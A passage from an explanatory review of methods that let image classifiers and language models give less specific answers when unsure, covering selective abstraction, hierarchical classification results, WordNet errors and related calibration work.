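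Hierarchical selective classification gave that answer for 6% of such images on a dataset of cars, 7% on aircraft, 12% on birds, 17% on CIFAR-100 and 34% on iNaturalist-2019. Arbor, the paper's own method, learns during training how much probability to reserve for the unlabelled class, and it gave that answer for between 68% and 85% of such images.

The main problem is the method's input probabilities. Standard training does not teach a classifier to reserve probability for a class missing from the labels, so the classifier becomes confident in a nearby known class. A rule that moves up the tree only when confidence is low therefore does not move. Mohammad and Younis set the threshold to keep answers specific, which also limits how often any method can give a more general one. None of the seven hierarchical classifiers in the comparison exceeded 17% on cars, birds or aircraft.

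The other studies test similar ideas rather than this method itself. Park and colleagues used a network with a separate classifier for each of three levels, and trained it on ImageNet images of which 39.4% had only the broadest label. They compared two stopping rules. The first gave the deepest label with at least 0.9 confidence. The second continued until a specific prediction contradicted a broader one, for example by predicting a breed of dog after "bird". The confidence rule often stopped too early because similar classes split the probability between them, and the consistency rule reached deeper correct answers more often.

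Climbing would also stop early in such cases, by design, as with the brain scan. Park and colleagues compared the rules at a single threshold, and a lower threshold would have given more specific answers. Their consistency rule needs no threshold, but it doesn't let the user request a particular accuracy.

For *RealBirdID* (2026), Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues collected 3,253 photographs of birds that even an expert could identify only to genus, because the view was blocked, the image quality was poor or the species could be told only by its call. They added 31,885 images with a known species, and tested CLIP-style models and general multimodal models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. They summed the species probabilities within each genus to get the probability of that genus, and varied a threshold on the probability of the most likely species.

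The models often named the right genus. BioCLIP, a model for biological images, did so for 57.6% of the images that experts could not identify to species. But its confidence did not indicate when it should stop at genus. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the models scored between 39 and 53 at separating these images from the ones experts could identify to species.

This is directly relevant to Climbing, which uses the same signal to decide whether to leave a leaf. One reason for caution is that the CLIP-style models were zero-shot, the kind that did badly in the ImageNet comparison. Another is that the two sets of images differ in other ways. Every model named the genus more accurately on the supposedly harder set, probably because it contains many familiar birds such as crows and gulls.

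The practical system most similar to Climbing monitors insects. In *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*, Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a dataset of about a million images from 1,801 videos, with 34 classes on five levels. The network starts from the most specific class on its predicted path and moves up until its confidence exceeds 0.6. Climbing calculates the confidence of a broad class by summing leaf probabilities, whereas this network has a separately trained output for every class.

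At each level below the top, the network was confident enough to answer for 93% to 96% of the images with a label at that level, and 82% to 87% of those answers were correct. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it answered for 77% to 89% of the images, and 85% to 92% of those answers were correct.

These figures show the expected trade-off, but little about how useful the fallback is. At the most specific level, only 0.46% of images fell below the threshold of 0.6. Another 7% received a broader answer because the network had already chosen a shorter path. At the second level, which separates beetles from flies, 5.92% fell below the threshold. The only broader answers left were "insect" and "arachnid", which are of little use to someone with an insect trap.

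### Errors in the tree

The ImageNet results also depend on WordNet, which contains mistakes. *The LLM Bottleneck*, a study of how models that process both images and text handle hierarchies, lists several. WordNet places the indigo bunting under finches, although it belongs to the cardinal family. It has a separate class for "tusker", a colloquial word for an elephant, and it lists "instrument" and "musical instrument" side by side, although the first includes the second.

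Such mistakes affect both the answers and their scores. If a model backs off from "indigo bunting" to "finch", the user receives a false answer that both hierarchical risk and the accuracy guarantee count as correct, because they rely on the same tree.

Park and colleagues found that the depth of ImageNet classes in WordNet varies from 5 to 19 levels, and that 30% of the classes, including minivan, have more than one valid path to the top. Goren and colleagues require every class to have a single parent, so their tree omits some valid paths. A true answer that lies only on an omitted path counts as a mistake.

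Broad classes for man-made objects are a particular problem because many of them are abstract. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions about each level of the tree and was correct at 93% of the levels for animals but only 70% for man-made objects. The study suggests vague categories and photographs with several objects as possible causes. A vague category is also a poor substitute for a specific answer for users, even if it scores well on coverage.

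The gains were larger on iNat21, perhaps partly because its tree, which uses biological taxonomy, has fewer errors. But only six models were tested on iNat21, and they were also more accurate than most of the ImageNet models. Testing the same ImageNet models on a corrected tree would show how much the tree's errors matter.

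## Carrying the idea over to generated text

An image classifier gives one answer per photograph, but a language model writing a biography may make fifty separate claims, with more confidence in some than in others. Withholding the whole text over one doubtful date would discard everything the model got right. Deleting only the sentence with the date would often remove other facts too. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) propose selective abstraction, which makes the doubtful claims vaguer and leaves the others unchanged. They posted the paper in February 2026 and revised it in November.

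One of their examples is from the debut of Google's chatbot Bard in February 2023. Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which was wrong by almost two decades. If Bard had said only that the telescope had taken pictures of such a planet, the sentence would have been true and still informative.

WordNet records that a Labrador is a dog, but no existing tree lists every claim a language model might generate, together with its broader versions. In selective abstraction, the model writes the broader versions itself.

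### From draft to revised text

The same model carries out every step, with a new prompt each time and no retraining. It first writes an answer as usual, then splits it into claims that each state one fact about one entity. For example, "Jennifer Coolidge is an American actress" becomes two claims, one about nationality and one about profession. The model then gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100.

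For each claim below the threshold, the model writes a chain of more general versions. Each version changes one detail and has to follow from the one before. A date might go from "March 3, 1920" to "March 1920", "1920", "the 1920s" and "the 20th century", and a birthplace from Warsaw to Poland to Europe. The chain stops when the next version would be trivial.

The model also gives a confidence for every version, and the method keeps the most specific one above the threshold. Suppose the five versions of the date score 40, 50, 70, 88 and 97. A threshold of 85 gives "the 1920s", a threshold of 95 gives "the 20th century", and a threshold of 98 removes the claim. Finally, the model rewrites the remaining claims as continuous prose.

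Like Climbing, this procedure never makes a correct claim incorrect, as long as each version follows from the previous one. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from 150 chains by hand and judged 96.2% of them valid. Of the other 22 steps, 15 changed a different part of the claim and 7 did not follow from the previous version.

The confidence scores differ more from those of the image method, which sums leaf probabilities. Here the model generates a number, and the prompt includes an instruction to score more general claims higher. The scores therefore rise along the chain partly because the model follows this instruction, and the size of each rise is the model's guess.

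### Measuring information and errors

To measure how informative a claim is, Goren and colleagues reuse the coverage formula from the image method. They replace the leaves under a node with the entities that fit the claim, and the full set of leaves with all entities of that type. The counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts that lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28. Coverage is the total score of the claims in the revised text divided by the total for the original.

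Coverage measures how much detail remains, including detail that is wrong. If a biography wrongly gives London as the birthplace, correcting this to "born in Europe" lowers coverage, although the reader loses nothing of value.

Wikidata is also an incomplete record of the world. To test the counts, Goren and colleagues had an AI agent with web access estimate the same quantities for 500 claims. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 and differed by 0.135 on average, which is more than the difference between the scores for London and England. The errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the measure is more reliable for a long text than for a single claim. A human annotator's estimates for 100 of the claims had a correlation of 0.80 with the Wikidata scores and 0.9998 with the agent's. The close agreement between the human and the agent is surprising for open-ended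 estimates, and may mean that they relied on the same web sources.

Risk is the share of claims in the text that a fact-checking agent cannot support from Wikipedia. On 500 hand-labelled items, 92.2% of the claims the agent accepted were correct (precision), and it accepted 90.5% of the correct claims (recall). A true but obscure detail can count as an error if the agent finds no evidence for it, and making that detail vaguer may then lower the measured risk.

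This calculation excludes deleted claims, whereas hierarchical risk counts a refusal as correct. The 2026 paper therefore reports the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) using the older kind of risk and the newer kind of coverage.

### What the tests found

Goren and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They prompted the models with 183 requests for biographies from the FactScore benchmark and 76 questions on 38 subjects from the LongFact benchmark.

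They compared selective abstraction with two other methods that use a threshold. One deletes every doubtful claim. The other, claim-by-claim self-revision, has the model rewrite each doubtful claim once, freely, without first writing a chain. The table shows the percentage by which selective abstraction lowered AURC.

| Model | Against deletion, FactScore | Against deletion, LongFact | Against self-revision, FactScore | Against self-revision, LongFact |
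|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.61 | 10.65 | 17.28 | 13.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.26 | 20.40 | −0.36 | 7.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.81 | 13.95 | 11.31 | 12.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.22 | 11.25 | 3.11 | 2.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.47 | 9.93 | 4.34 | 5.06 |
| Average | 20.68 | 13.24 | 7.13 | 8.28 |

The advantage over deletion is clear for every model. It also held when Goren and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on FactScore using confidence based on word probabilities instead of the model's stated confidence. GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage reduction in AURC, but the absolute change was fairly small because that model made few errors to begin with. Its AURC (multiplied by 100) fell from 11.64 to 7.49, while that of gpt-oss-120b fell from 60.43 to 44.56.

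The advantage over self-revision is much smaller, so most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting doubtful claims at all rather than from the chain. For gpt-oss-120b on FactScore, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.10% to 2.39%, so the result is a tie. The gain of 11.31% for gpt-oss-20b lies outside its reported interval of 16.38% to 22.96%, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the claims in one answer were independent.

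Other methods produce a single revised text, with no threshold the user can adjust to trade coverage against risk. The simplest prompts the model to review its whole answer and remove or soften uncertain claims. Averaged over the models, its risk at the same coverage was 11.15 percentage points higher than that of selective abstraction on FactScore and 4.47 points higher on LongFact. For GPT-5.2 on LongFact, however, the difference was only 0.04 points, so one extra prompt did about as well as the whole procedure.

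A biography of the film director George Cukor, written by gpt-oss-20b, shows what the method can do and where it fails. The original had a risk of 69.77%. It said Cukor was born on August 4, 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota, and died in August 1993 at the age of 94. Cukor was born in New York City in July 1899 and died in 1983. At a threshold of 75, the method replaced the birth date with "the 1890s", which is correct. Risk fell to 38.24%, with coverage of 68.16%. The false birthplace and date of death stayed in the text.

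At a threshold of 98, both errors were gone and risk was 16.67%, but coverage had fallen to 17.92%. The biography now ended with the statement that Cukor was an older adult at the end of his life.

### Limits and the authors' replies

The error about Cukor's birthplace remained because the model gave it high confidence. Any threshold strict enough to remove such an error would also remove a lot of correct detail. Goren and colleagues accept that their method depends on the confidence score. They compared several scores for gpt-oss-120b on FactScore and found stated confidence the best. It ranked a random correct claim above a random wrong one 74% of the time, against 69% for the best score based on word probabilities. They expect the method to improve as models become better calibrated.

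Vaguer text may also be less useful. To test this, Goren and colleagues showed 100 pairs of original and revised answers to another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without saying which was which. It judged each pair three times, and the majority verdict favoured the revised answer in 58 cases and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human annotator who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

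The result depended on which model had written the answer. For gpt-oss-120b, the revised answer won 18 times out of 20 and never lost. For GPT-5.2, the revised answer won 3 times and lost 12. Goren and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's original answers were often just as correct as the revised ones and contained more detail. This is weak evidence, with only 20 pairs per model, but it suggests that the method is least useful for the models people would most want to use. A lower threshold might help, since it would leave more of a reliable answer intact.

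The extra steps also take time. On ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took 109 seconds to write an ordinary answer at low reasoning effort and 231 seconds at high effort. Low effort followed by selective abstraction took 281 seconds. Goren and colleagues say this is comparable to high effort and lowers risk further, to 64.18% at a threshold of 80, against 79.28% for high effort. However, it also lost about a quarter of the information in the draft.

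The comparison is less favourable to selective abstraction on gpt-oss-20b. High-effort reasoning and selective abstraction at a threshold of 20 took similar times and both ended with a risk of about 80%, but selective abstraction kept only 62.7% of its draft's information. Longer reasoning looks like the better choice for this model. The timings are also based on the model working on many claims in parallel, so they understate the total computation.

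To target a particular risk, a user can set the threshold by applying the same quantile method to claims as to images. Over 100 random calibration sets for each model and benchmark, the average risk came close to the target. The theorem behind the method assumes that claims are exchangeable, which is doubtful for claims from the same answer. A model that confuses two people will get many claims wrong at once, so the risk should vary more than the theorem predicts. The theorem also appears to count deleted claims as correct. If so, the error rate among the remaining claims can exceed the target.

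Goren and colleagues tested the threshold on unfamiliar data by fitting it on LongFact and applying it to FactScore. The trade-off was worse than on LongFact, but the risk stayed broadly in line with the targets. This was a mild test, since both benchmarks ask factual questions that Wikipedia can often answer. It provides little evidence about medical or legal texts, for which Goren and colleagues recommend separate definitions of risk and coverage, along with human review.

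### Other ways to answer less specifically

The idea of matching an answer's level of detail to what the model knows is older than selective abstraction. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. They also proposed DRAG, which samples several answers and returns what those answers have in common. If a model gives three birth dates that differ in day and month but all fall in 1958, DRAG answers "1958".

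Counting broader answers as correct raised the accuracy of ordinary answers by about 5 points and that of DRAG's answers by nearly 20 points. So the models contained more knowledge than their over-precise answers showed. Yona and colleagues caution that broad answers are also easier to guess. A model may give Russia as someone's birthplace only because the person's name sounds Russian. The broader claims in selective abstraction may also be lucky guesses.

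DRAG's designers intended it for short answers, where comparing samples is much easier. Goren and her co-authors adapted it to long texts and found that its risk was 16 to 26 points higher than selective abstraction's at the same coverage.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, is the closest predecessor to selective abstraction and appeared a year before it, in February 2025. It also rewrites claims to trade specificity for factuality, but it derives the broader versions from the model's own alternative answers. The method samples 100 answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and starts from the most common group. It then adds similar groups one at a time, and a language model writes a claim that describes each enlarged set. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kiev, which was wrong, but the broadest version,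 a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine, was correct.

This approach bases each broader claim on answers sampled from the model, whereas selective abstraction relies on the model's stated confidence. But this approach needs many samples for every question. To reduce that number, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on the finished rewrites, and it then made claims from biographies more accurate without any sampling. No direct test has compared this method with selective abstraction.

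Later work has found mixed benefits from making claims vaguer. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a system keep each claim, replace it with one broader version or omit it. They tested it on GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. They scored a supported original claim 1, a supported broader one 0.6, an omission 0 and an unsupported claim −1. The original answers averaged 0.846. Omitting claims raised the average to 0.902, and also allowing broader versions raised it only to 0.913.

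About 92% of GPT-5.4's original claims had support, so few were left to rescue. A longer chain of versions might have rescued more. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy, and they recommend always reporting how much supported detail remains.

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) train models to choose the right level of detail from the start, which avoids editing afterwards. They sampled 20 answers to each question about a date or place and found the most specific value that at least 16 answers shared. They then trained the model to give that value or, if there was none, to say that it did not know. Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 points across four models.

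Much of such a gain could come from making every answer vaguer. Ellinger and Groh therefore compared their models with a rule that cuts every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year, chosen in hindsight to give the best score. They report that the three smaller models beat this rule, but the largest, Gemma 4 31B, did not.
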